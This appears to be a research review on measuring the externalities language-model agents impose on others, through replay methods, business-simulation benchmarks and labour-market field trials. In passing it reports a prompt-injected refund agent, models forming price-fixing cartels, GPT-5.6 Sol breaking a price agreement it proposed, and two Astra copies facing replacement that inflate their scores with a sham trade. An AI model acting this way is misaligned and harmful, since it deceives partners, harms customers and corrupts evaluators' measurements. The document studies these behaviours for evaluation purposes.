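When a language-model agent fails, researchers can also change one step and rerun the rest. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The last step only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's program reruns the agent many times from a chosen step, letting the model choose again, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs.

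Rerunning from one step also reruns every later step, which can make a harmless step look important. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome. The agent gets that step wrong 30% of the time, and did so in the recorded run. Rerunning from step 1 or step 2 leads to a bad outcome 30% of the time, while rerunning only step 3 always does, so steps 1 and 2 seem equally responsible. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is step 2. Shah has tested the method only on artificial models with known causes.

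A second attempt can also succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for single steps whose replacement turns a failure into a success when the agent continues from there. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore the situation before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the original action, then subtract its success rate from that of the new action. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the score is +60 percentage points.

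Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop by replacing one action in each. The best score was +51.3 points, although the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. The score shows that replacing an action would have changed the result, but that action may not have been the original cause. The score also covers only the agent's own task, so to measure harm to a customer or another agent, an evaluator would have to record that party's outcome in both sets of continuations.

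The other party must then be able to respond. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a chatbot's replies and replays the user's later messages from the original conversation. This isolates the effect on the chatbot, but a real user might have responded differently to the changed reply. Like the frozen AI in the sepsis example, a user whose messages are fixed can't pass on an effect. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) compares only the agent's next decision with and without a change in what it sees, because a full rerun takes a lot of resources and may diverge for unrelated reasons. This avoids those unrelated differences but leaves out everything that happens later.

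### Why two conversations don't share their luck

Exact copies of a situation can still go on to have different random events. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each one with the same seed and continued it with a fixed program instead of a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run. When tools failed 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 differed. Unrelated random numbers would have produced about as many differences.

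The saved copy contained the environment but not the program's position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored that position, all 24 continuations matched. Comparing copies would not have revealed the error, because five copies restored with the same seed had always agreed with one another. Checking the final grades would not have revealed it either, because they were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish how often a restored run matches the original when nothing has been changed.

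A language model on a company's servers can give different answers to the same input even on its most predictable setting, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests. Shah found that a model running alone on a local computer with a fixed seed gives identical answers to the same input, but this only helps while both runs have the same text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a score, and one way to choose is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. An evaluator could reuse these random numbers after changing the conversation, but *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) explains why the result may be meaningless. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it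 meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The random numbers that favoured "2" with the bear favour "2" again, so the agent that acted cautiously now acts recklessly.

In free text, an extra word shifts every later token, so the random number for the tenth token applies to a different part of the sentence. Researchers can avoid this in simulated epidemics by giving each event a permanent label, but once two conversations diverge, their tenth messages are no longer the same event.

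Pona and colleagues propose keeping the meaning of a choice constant instead of the token. They classify the agent's action with the bear as cautious, infer how likely a cautious choice is with the lion, and then pick an action that fits. In a text game and two writing tasks, this kept the meaning more consistent than reusing the random numbers. But somebody has to choose the categories, as with the order of outcomes in the sepsis model. The choice could matter because an agent that hid out of caution might act differently with the lion than one that hid because it knew about bears.

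Without shared luck, an evaluator can still continue both versions many times and compare the averages. This gives the externality but only a range for the harm. Suppose a customer gets the right order in 60% of continuations after the agent's original action and in 80% after the replacement. The original action deprives the customer of the right order in 20% to 40% of cases, and running more continuations won't narrow that range.

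## CEO Arena: replacing one company's agent and measuring its rivals

CEO Arena, a benchmark from September 2026, measures externalities between language models. Yan and colleagues put eight models in charge of eight competing companies for 500 simulated days. For each model, they then ran the market again with a simple fixed rule managing its company and compared what the seven rivals earned in the two runs.

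### The market

Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same stock of three products, A, B and C, priced at $40, $75 and $135. Once a week, the model running each company can change its prices, orders from suppliers, advertising, product development, customer support and capacity. It has access to its own accounts and its rivals' prices, but not their accounts, and the companies can't message each other. The model starts a new conversation each week, so it relies on its own notes from earlier weeks.

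A company's score is its cash on day 500, plus the liquidation value of its stock, minus its initial value of $516,000. If its cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and stops trading.

The companies affect one another mainly through a shared pool of customers. On a typical day there are about 690 potential purchases, and each customer picks one product or buys nothing. Write v for the attractiveness of an offer, which depends on its price, quality, service and advertising. The probability that a customer picks product *j* from company *i* is

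exp(v_ij) / [exp(v_nothing) + Σ exp(v)],

where the sum runs over every product that any company has on offer. When one company improves its offer, the denominator grows and every other company's chance of a sale falls.

Suppose each company has one product with exp(v) = 1, and that exp(v_nothing) = 2. Each company then sells to 10 of every 100 customers. If one company raises its exp(v) to 1.5, it sells to 14.3 and each rival sells to 9.5. Of its 4.3 extra sales, 3.3 come from rivals and 1.0 from people who would have bought nothing.

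### Matched replacement

Unlike Melting Pot, CEO Arena specifies a comparison run. Its reference policy, Rule CEO, keeps the starting prices, reorders stock up to fixed targets and spends $175 a day on development, marketing, reliability and support. It does not adjust to rivals or market conditions. Yan and colleagues chose its settings from 24 candidates by simulating 72 markets without any language models. Rule CEO lost $47,000 on average but still did better than five of the eight models.

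To measure the effect of model B, the evaluators compare a market run by all eight models with one in which Rule CEO replaces B. Both markets use the same seed, so general conditions such as overall demand follow the same path. The other seven models remain in both markets and can react to whatever happens.

B's private difference is its own score minus Rule CEO's score in the same seat. CEO Arena also reports the effect on each rival separately. With S for a company's score,

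directed externality of B on A = S_A (all eight models) − S_A (Rule CEO in B's seat).

B's private difference and its seven directed externalities add up to the market difference, the change in the total score of all eight companies.

The directed externality of B on A includes A's response to B and the responses of the other six companies, so it doesn't isolate B's direct effect on A. These responses happen within a single 500-day run, whereas the study of the simulated stock exchange compared markets in equilibrium.

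One run with all eight models serves as the comparison for all eight replacements, so each seed needs nine runs instead of sixteen. But an unusual result in that run affects all eight comparisons. Yan and colleagues ran the nine lineups at three seeds (11, 29 and 47), for a total of 27 main runs. They added 26 more at seed 11. Eighteen of these repeat each of the nine lineups twice, and eight use an inactive company as the reference instead of Rule CEO.

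### Private gains and rivals' gains

The table gives averages over the three seeds, in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Private difference | Externality on the seven rivals together | Market difference | Seeds with a positive market difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 | 2 of 3 |
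| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +14 | −98 | −84 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327 | −131 | −458 | 0 of 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460 | −180 | −640 | 0 of 3 |

Astra and Sol made similar gains for themselves but had opposite effects on their rivals. A model that scores poorly can still harm its rivals. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Rule CEO would have done in its place, and its rivals lost more than those of any other model.

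The eight companies together lost money in all three markets run entirely by models. Astra's positive market difference therefore means that the companies lost less with it than with Rule CEO.

The largest directed externalities were between particular pairs. Qwen's presence was worth $346,000 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Sol's cost Claude Sonnet 5 $196,000.

### Suggested mechanisms

Yan and colleagues used the companies' accounts to look for explanations. The change in a rival's score equals the change in its revenue, minus the change in its spending, plus the change in the value of its leftover stock. The table gives these changes for the seven rivals combined, in thousands of dollars.

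| | Revenue | Spending | Leftover stock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's rivals | −437 | −793 | −6 | +350 |
| Sol's rivals | −1,066 | −882 | −37 | −221 |

Both models took sales from their rivals. Sol took more because it attracted 13,000 to 16,000 more consumer orders than Rule CEO did, while Astra attracted 6,000 to 7,000 more. Astra's rivals still did better than they did against Rule CEO, because they cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, spent $150,000 to $320,000 less on innovation projects when competing with Astra than when competing with Rule CEO.

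If this explanation is right, Astra's benefit to others depends on their mistakes. Most of the models lost money, so anything that led them to spend less could raise their scores. Rivals that already spent sensibly might have lost sales and gained nothing.

Sol's effect on Claude Sonnet 5 may also involve spending, but in this case an increase. At all three seeds, Sonnet spent more on development and innovation beside Sol than beside Rule CEO. At seed 11, it went bankrupt on day 371 beside Sol but survived beside Rule CEO.

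Doubao copied DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes added its own discounts, which may have reduced its profits. But at seed 11, leftover stock explains nearly all of the $151,000 by which Doubao scored lower beside DeepSeek V4 Pro than beside Rule CEO. In the run with Rule CEO, Doubao raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each, spent $469,000 on supplies in a single day and soon ran out of cash. It still owned stock with a liquidation value of $152,000, which counts towards the score. Doubao stayed in business until day 304 beside DeepSeek V4 Pro and only until day 110 beside Rule CEO, so if the evaluators had measured harm by how long a company survives, they would have found that DeepSeek V4 Pro helped Doubao.

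Yan and colleagues present these mechanisms as hypotheses. They checked the models' notes against the decisions that followed. The notes and decisions show that Doubao meant to match a price and did so, but not what it would have earned otherwise. One could test the spending explanation for Sonnet directly by fixing Sonnet's development budget in both runs and seeing whether Sol still harms it.

### How much of the result is noise

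At seed 11, Sol's effect on Claude Sonnet 5 was −$340,000 in the main comparison but −$39,000 and −$48,000 in the two repeats. Runs with the same seed can differ because the seed doesn't fix what the language models write, and a different decision in an early week can change the rest of the run.

Between the main runs and the repeats, Yan and colleagues also changed how the system recovered from unfinished decisions and removed a limit on the total output of Astra and Sol. Sonnet failed to submit a decision in 24% of its weeks in the main runs and in 9% in the repeats. Some of the difference in Sol's effect may therefore come from the change in settings.

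Each of the eight models can affect seven others, which makes 56 directed pairs. Yan and colleagues had five comparisons for each pair, one from each main seed and two from the repeats. They singled out pairs whose mean effect, positive or negative, was larger in size than its standard deviation. The four pairs that met this criterion were Astra's effects on the two DeepSeek models, Sol's on Sonnet, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's on Doubao.

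About as many would pass if no model affected any other. The usual test statistic for a mean is

t = mean / (standard deviation / √n).

With n = 5, the mean exceeds the standard deviation in magnitude exactly when |t| exceeds √5, or 2.24. If the five results are independent and normally distributed around zero, t follows Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom and falls outside ±2.24 with a probability of 8.9%. On average, about 5 of the 56 pairs would then pass by chance.

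Agreement in sign isn't convincing either. Four pairs had the same sign in all five comparisons, but we would expect 3.5 such pairs by chance, since each pair has a 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16 probability of matching in all five.

The five comparisons aren't fully independent, because three share a seed. If results from the same seed tend to be similar, even more pairs would pass by chance. Yan and colleagues call their criterion descriptive and don't present it as a significance test. Five comparisons are too few to find the directed effects, so those effects may still exist.

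The number of comparisons needed follows from a standard formula. Astra's average effect per rival was $50,000, and a typical pair's results had a standard deviation of about $120,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (120/50)² ≈ 45

independent comparisons. Each set of nine runs provides one comparison for every pair, so this means 405 runs, 15 times as many as in the main evaluation. The 53 runs that Yan and colleagues made used at least 8.25 billion tokens, so 405 would use about 63 billion. Anyone who wants to search all 56 pairs for effects also needs a stricter significance level. Dividing the 5% by 56 raises the requirement to about 100 comparisons.

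Adding up each model's seven directed effects gives its total externality in each comparison, in thousands of dollars:

| | Seed 11 | Seed 11, first repeat | Seed 11, second repeat | Seed 29 | Seed 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | +366 | −168 | +313 | +519 | +167 |
| Sol | −333 | −347 | −320 | +197 | −528 |

Across the three main seeds, the 95% interval for total externality is −$88,000 to +$789,000 for Astra and −$1,153,000 to +$710,000 for Sol. Both intervals include zero, so either model's externality could be positive or negative. There is stronger evidence that the two models differ, since Astra's rivals did better than Sol's in every column, by $179,000 to $698,000. But these two were picked from eight models because their results differ, which tends to exaggerate the contrast.

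At seed 11, Sol's total externality hardly changed between repeats, although its effect on Sonnet changed by about $300,000. The amount Sol takes from its rivals may be more predictable than which of them loses it, but three runs are too few to tell.

### An inactive company as the reference

The eight runs with an inactive company test how much the results depend on using Rule CEO as the reference. The inactive company keeps its initial prices and stock targets for 500 days and spends nothing on advertising, development or support. It scored $99,000 to $145,000 less than Rule CEO in the same seat. The table compares the two references at seed 11, in thousands of dollars.

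| Model | Rivals, against Rule CEO | Rivals, against inactivity | Market, against Rule CEO | Market, against inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +170 | −152 | +299 | +77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −333 | −354 | −188 | −108 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +68 | −500 | +102 | −368 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −236 | −124 | −315 | −76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −55 | −259 | −110 | −210 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −624 | −622 | −730 | −583 |
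| Claude Sonnet 5 | −37 | −245 | −282 | −376 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −199 | +102 | −659 | −236 |

Astra's rivals are $170,000 better off than they would be against Rule CEO, but $152,000 worse off than they would be against an inactive company. The two figures are consistent if competition from Rule CEO costs the same seven rivals $323,000 compared with inactivity.

Noise could also explain the change of sign. There is only one run with an inactive company in Astra's seat, and at this seed Astra's total externality against Rule CEO ranged from −$168,000 to +$366,000. Across the other seats, replacing Rule CEO with the inactive company changed the rivals' combined score by between −$301,000 and +$569,000. The average change was +$114,000, with a standard error of $96,000, so it isn't clear that Rule CEO lowers its rivals' scores.

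The market difference kept its sign for seven of the eight models, and Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the overall pattern doesn't depend on Rule CEO. But the market difference includes the model's own result. For instance, Doubao's market difference against Rule CEO is −$659,000, and $460,000 of that is its own loss. Both comparisons also subtract from the same three runs of the eight-model market, so luck in those runs shifts both results in the same direction.

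For the rivals alone, the sign stayed the same for only five of the eight models. It stayed the same for 33 of the 56 directed pairs, compared with 28 expected by chance.

### Customers lost to a better competitor

Even a precisely measured negative externality in this market might not be a harm worth preventing. A company that offers a better product at a lower price takes customers from its rivals, which is how competition is supposed to work. Yan and colleagues note that the companies' returns leave out consumers' welfare, so the benchmark measures the rivals' losses but not their former customers' gains.

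In the earlier example, a company can raise its exp(v) from 1 to 1.5 for the simulator's mainstream customers by cutting the price of product B from $75 to $67.63, since each dollar off the price raises v by 0.055. Each unit costs the company $48. Under this model of choice, the customers' average gain is the increase in the logarithm of the denominator, divided by 0.055, which here is ln(10.5/10)/0.055, or 89 cents each.

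| | Change per 100 customers |
|---|---|
| Company that cuts its price | +$10 |
| Its seven rivals | −$90 |
| All eight companies | −$80 |
| Customers | +$89 |
| Companies and customers together | +$9 |

CEO Arena would record a private gain, harm to the rivals and a loss for the market, although the companies and their customers are better off overall. An evaluator could calculate the customers' gain from the choices the simulator already models. But advertising needs separate treatment because it also raises v, even though more advertising alone doesn't make a product worth more to its buyer.

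Price-fixing has the opposite effect on the measure. If all eight companies agree to charge more, their scores may rise at the customers' expense, and the model that proposed the agreement will appear to have benefited its rivals. The companies in CEO Arena can't communicate, so they can't explicitly agree on prices, but language models have done so in other settings.

### Cartels and broken agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

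In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

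Rivals can also lose money because a competitor deceives them. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a round in July 2026 in which all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

A rival that loses a sale to a $2.14 drink loses the same amount whether or not there was an agreement, so the externality alone can't separate fair competition from deception. A reference policy that competes just as hard but keeps its agreements could separate them, because the difference between the two runs would measure how much breaking agreements harms rivals. Byrd's trader that could not place and cancel orders served a similar purpose in the study of spoofing.

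Vending-Bench Arena reports every participant's final balance but doesn't repeat rounds with one agent replaced. TechFeed reports that in the July round, Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Without a replacement run to compare against, Kimi's low balance doesn't show that the others harmed it.

The solo version, Vending-Bench 2, provides a rough comparison in which the competitors' positions are empty. One model runs a business for a simulated year, and its headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone, about $4,200 more than it had at the end of the July round. If the two versions are otherwise alike, the difference estimates how much its two competitors together cost it. This estimate rests on a single competitive round and can't be divided between Sol and Kimi.

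### Suppliers, rivals and retailers in CoffeeBench

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a supply chain with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers over 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 run the other five companies. The benchmark scores only the tested roaster's net income, but an appendix gives the average income of all six companies over three runs. The appendix also includes runs with a rule-based roaster and with an idle one. These serve as reference policies, so the externalities can be calculated by subtraction. The table gives them in thousands of dollars.

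| Model and reference | Private difference | Farmers | Rival roaster | Retailers | All five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, against the rule | +12.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 | +6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, against the rule | +11.2 | +6.0 | −6.8 | +9.2 | +8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, against the rule | +2.4 | +5.9 | −10.7 | +19.0 | +14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, against the idle roaster | +18.7 | +2.4 | −13.5 | +21.9 | +10.8 |

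The companies have different roles, so these figures show which ones lose income when a model does well. All three models took income from the rival roaster. Opus 5.5 sold at low prices, which helped the retailers most and left it with little income.

Sonnet 5.5 bargained hard with the farmers, and Sugiura and colleagues conclude that its lead was largely a transfer from its suppliers. The comparison with Astra shows this clearly, since the farmers earned $7,400 less with Sonnet 5.5 than with Astra. They earned only $1,400 less than with the rule-based roaster, which may be noise, since that roaster's own income had a standard deviation of $3,500 across three runs. They earned more than with the idle roaster, which buys no beans. Sonnet 5.5's total externality also changes sign between the rule-based and idle references, as Astra's did in CEO Arena.

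Another CoffeeBench experiment shows that agents can inflate the scores an evaluator would use to measure harm. The researchers told two copies of GPT-6 Astra, each running one roaster, that they would be replaced unless they reached a net income of $8,000 in 30 days. In one run, the copies sold each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, and each booked a profit of almost $12,000. The scores would therefore show each copy greatly benefiting the other. One of them then refused both retailers' orders for roasted coffee, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first. Revaluing the stock at the end of the run made such trades unprofitable, and they became rare.

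### Market-wide statistics in Market-Bench

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) had 20 language models bid for limited stock and resell it over six rounds. It reports each model's profit and market-wide statistics, averaged over ten runs. The Gini coefficient of wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, the combined share of the four largest sellers rose from 23% to 33%, and the proportion of sellers still active fell to about 40%.

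These changes could have occurred with or without harm by the leading models. One model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid, which its competitors did not cause. Other sellers may have gone without stock because the leaders outbid them. To tell these cases apart, Zheng and colleagues would need to replace a leading model with a reference bidder and run the market again.

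## Job placement trials: measuring harm when the world cannot be rerun

An evaluator can run a simulated market twice from the same seed, with a different model in charge of one company each time. The real world cannot be rerun, so once an agent has been deployed there, nobody can find out how last year's other job applicants would have fared without it. In field experiments, researchers instead choose at random which towns get an intervention and use the remaining towns to estimate what would have happened, on average, without it.

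A French trial in 235 local labour markets tested whether unemployed graduates who were helped to find work took jobs that other people would otherwise have had. The help came from human advisers, but the same question would apply to an AI agent that finds jobs for its users.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

An A/B test randomly gives some people a new treatment and the rest the usual one, then compares the two groups' average scores. Suppose everyone in a town would score 10 without the new treatment. Half the people get it and rise to 12 at the expense of the other half, who fall to 8. The measured benefit is 12 − 8 = 4, although the town's average is still 10.

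The test goes wrong because the untreated people no longer show what would have happened without the treatment. It assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is called the "stable unit treatment value assumption". When this assumption fails, any harm to the untreated adds to the apparent benefit. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) points out that a policy could look successful even if all it did was harm the control group.

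Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error, and treating a larger share of them can increase the error. Suppose each treated person gains 2 points and the untreated lose the same total, split equally among them. If a share *p* of the town is treated, each untreated person loses 2p/(1 − p), so the measured difference between the groups is 2/(1 − p). That difference is 2.2 points when a tenth of the people are treated, 4 at half and 8 at three-quarters, although the town's average stays the same.

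### Two rounds of random assignment

In 2007, the French Ministry of Labour decided to pay private agencies to help young graduates find work. The programme was for people under 30 with at least a two-year degree who had been out of work or underemployed for six months in a row, or for 12 of the past 18 months. An adviser was supposed to meet each participant weekly and look for suitable openings. The agencies received a quarter of their fee when someone enrolled, 40% when that person signed a job contract of more than six months, and the rest if the person was still employed six months later.

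Crépon and colleagues used two-stage randomisation. They sorted the 235 areas, each served by one public employment office, into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to be offered the programme in each area at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose that share of each area's eligible job seekers at random. Everyone else kept the office's usual service, which is the reference policy here.

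The first round of randomisation is needed to measure harm. If officials had chosen the shares, they might have sent more help to towns where jobs were scarce. Untreated people in those towns would then have done badly even if the programme had taken nothing from them.

The researchers selected 29,636 people for a survey, and 21,431 of them answered it eight months after assignment. Many reported already having a job when the trial began, so the main analysis covers the 11,806 who did not. The outcome is whether a person had long-term work, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months.

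### Direct, spillover and total effects

Hudgens and Halloran defined the effects that such a trial can measure in 2008, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates them for vaccines, which can also protect people who don't receive them. Write Y(1, p) for the average outcome of treated people in towns where a share *p* is treated, Y(0, p) for untreated people in the same towns, and Y(0, 0) for people in towns where nobody is treated. Then

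- direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p),
- spillover effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0),
- total effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) = direct effect + spillover effect,
- overall effect = p × total effect + (1 − p) × spillover effect.

The spillover effect is the average externality on an untreated person. The total effect corresponds to the private difference, except that a treated person's neighbours may also be treated. The overall effect is the change in the average outcome of everyone in the town.

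The table shows these effects for the invented town when half its people are treated, and for the French trial, where they are measured in percentage points of long-term employment.

| Effect | Who is compared | Invented town | French trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Treated and untreated people in the same towns | 12 − 8 = +4 | +2.5 |
| Spillover | Untreated people in treated towns and people in untreated towns | 8 − 10 = −2 | −2.1 |
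| Total | Treated people and people in untreated towns | 12 − 10 = +2 | +0.3 |
| Overall | Everyone in treated towns and everyone in untreated towns | 10 − 10 = 0 | −0.4 |

"Treated" in the French column means a person was offered the programme. (The first two French figures add up to 0.4 instead of 0.3 because of rounding.) In the untreated towns, about 37% of people had long-term work after eight months. An A/B test within each town would have shown a gain of 2.5 points. The comparison with untreated towns shows that most of this gap arose because untreated people did worse in towns where others were offered the programme.

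The overall figure comes from a rough calculation by Crépon and colleagues. For every 1,000 people who took part, 36 found long-term work because of the programme, but 48 of the about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who didn't take part missed out on such work. That is a net loss of 12 jobs among 3,300 people, or 0.4 percentage points. The researchers warn against concluding that the programme reduced employment overall, because the margin of error includes zero.

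The total effect of an offer is close to zero partly because only 43% of the unemployed people who received one took it up. Those who took part were an estimated 3.6 points more likely to have long-term work than people in untreated areas, though this gain was not statistically significant. Those who declined faced the same extra competition as people who had never received an offer. The 3.6-point estimate assumes that displacement would have hurt those who took part and those who declined equally. If it would have hurt participants more, their true gain was smaller.

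Displacement also changes the programme's value for money. The programme cost €585 more per participant than the usual service. Based on the comparison within towns, spending €100,000 would have helped 9.7 more people find long-term work within eight months, but the net gain was zero after counting the losses to others.

### How strong the evidence of displacement is

The spillover estimate of −2.1 points has a standard error of 1.3, so its 95% interval runs from about −4.6 to +0.4. The trial surveyed thousands of people, but the spillover estimate compares only 47 untreated areas with the 141 areas where some but not all eligible people received an offer. The trial would have needed about three times as many areas, or roughly 700, to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 2.1 points at the usual 5% significance level.

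If the programme displaced people, the loss should grow with the share of eligible people who received an offer. The estimates follow this pattern, at −1.2 points where the share was a quarter, −2.6 at half and −3.9 at three-quarters. But their standard errors range from 1.5 to 2.5, so the differences could be due to chance. Competition for jobs also changed less than the shares did, because eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share from 25% to 75% extended the offer to another 9.5% of young job seekers, and fewer than half of those took part.

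The evidence is stronger in weak labour markets. In areas with above-median unemployment, untreated people who entered the trial between April and July 2008, and so looked for work during the recession, lost 7.7 points (standard error 3.0). In the rest of the sample, the loss was 0.9 points. In the weak markets, the offer put people 6.6 points ahead of their untreated neighbours but 1.1 points behind people in untreated areas. This fits the researchers' economic model, in which better searching mainly changes who gets the jobs when firms have few to fill. Standard models assume instead that firms create enough new jobs to absorb the extra applicants.

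Untreated men lost 4.3 points and untreated women lost 1.0. Crépon and colleagues had not expected this difference and have no firm explanation for it.

The survey could also have missed some of the harm, because it covered only eligible graduates. A graduate who got a job through the programme may have displaced someone outside it, with less education or a shorter spell of unemployment. In occupations where eligible graduates made up much of the competition, the spillover effect on fixed-term contracts was −4.0 points, compared with −1.3 overall. This suggests people outside the survey absorbed part of the loss in other occupations. But for all long-term work, the estimate in those same high-competition occupations was only −0.5, so the evidence is mixed.

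After 12 months, the direct effect had shrunk to +1.0 and the spillover effect to −0.1, and neither could be distinguished from zero. The harm was therefore mostly a delay in finding stable work. A single survey a year after assignment would have detected neither the benefit nor the harm.

### When the groups are not separate

The comparison between towns assumes partial interference, which means that people may affect others in their own group (here, their town) but not people in other groups. Suppose the program lowers employment among untreated people in a treated town by 2 percentage points. If some of them take jobs in an untreated town and lower employment there by 0.5 points, the trial measures a loss of only 1.5 points.

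Crépon and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the areas were large and French workers seldom moved. Only 17% of eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move for it. The results also held when the researchers left out the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas border each other. Any remaining spillover between areas would make the measured displacement too small.

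Users of a social network or a national website can't be sorted so neatly into towns. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, replace separate groups with an exposure mapping. This is a rule that takes the full list of who was treated and gives each person an exposure, such as "untreated, with at least one treated friend". The method has three steps:

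1. Use the known randomisation procedure to calculate π_i(d), the probability that person *i* gets exposure *d*.
2. Estimate the average outcome under exposure *d* as (1/N) × Σ Y_i/π_i(d), where N is the number of people in the study, Y_i is a person's outcome and the sum covers everyone who actually got exposure *d*.
3. Subtract the averages for two exposures to get the effect of one compared with the other.

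The weights are needed because a person's chance of exposure depends on how many friends they have. If one person in ten is treated, somebody with one friend has a 10% chance of having a treated friend, while somebody with ten friends has a 65% chance. In a simulation based on real school friendships, Aronow and Samii set the effect of a treated friend at roughly half an extra after-school activity. A simple comparison of averages overstated this effect by 0.42 activities, while the weighted estimates had no visible bias.

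They then applied the method to an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. The programme's researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 schools as hosts, then half of the eligible students in each host school as participants. One outcome was whether students reported wearing a wristband supporting the programme, which almost nobody in the other schools did. Participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to report wearing one than students in the other schools, and non-participants with a participating friend were about 15 points more likely. For non-participants without such a friend, the estimate was 6 points, with an interval from about −7 to +18. Because the spillover was positive, comparing participants only with non-participants in the same school would have understated the programme's effect.

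The exposure mapping must correctly describe who affects whom. If friends of friends also affect outcomes but the mapping omits them, people with the same recorded exposure are in different situations, and the estimate averages over those situations in proportions that depend on the experiment's design. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) compares this requirement to the assumption of no interference in an ordinary trial. For job seekers, a mapping would have to specify who competes with whom for which vacancies, which is hard to know in advance.

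### Field evidence on deployed algorithms

A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assigned AI agents or algorithms across separate markets, platforms or roads and recorded how others fared. The nearest evidence is an earlier Danish trial of automated job search advice, reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023). The public employment agency's website gave some job seekers personalised suggestions of vacancies and alternative occupations. As in France, the share of people who received the advice varied between regions.

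Where fewer than half of job seekers received the online job search advice, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5%. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor, puts the gain at more than 5%. Where more than three-quarters received the advice, recipients worked and earned about as much as the control group. A pilot in a few regions where only a small share of job seekers received the advice would therefore have predicted a gain that largely disappears in a national launch.

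These figures show that the advice helps less when competitors have it too. They describe the outcomes of people who received the advice, so they don't show how much people without it lost. Job application data suggest that the advice changed how people competed for vacancies in different occupations. Schools can face similar crowding. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) reports Neilson's finding that information and recommendation tools caused congestion in Chile's school choice system.

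*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a Swiss trial in which an algorithm recommended where to place refugees. The researchers randomised each case separately, with a probability of one half. They did not vary the share of algorithmic placements between regions, so the design alone can't show whether refugees placed by the algorithm took jobs from other refugees or from local residents.

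*Choose Your Agent* (2026) examined people who didn't use the AI, but in negotiation games rather than a real market. It compared them with players in games without AI, which is the right comparison for an externality. When players could let an AI negotiate for them, proposals made with its help created more joint gain than manual ones, and non-users earned more on average than users in the same games. The AI therefore did not seem to exploit people who negotiated for themselves. However, a trade in these games could benefit both sides, whereas two applicants can't both get the same job.

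A company could run a French-style trial of its own agent by randomly varying the share of people offered access in each city. It would also need outcomes for people who never used the agent, which its own records would not contain. The French researchers had this data because the Ministry of Labour's research department surveyed both treated and untreated people by internet, telephone and post.
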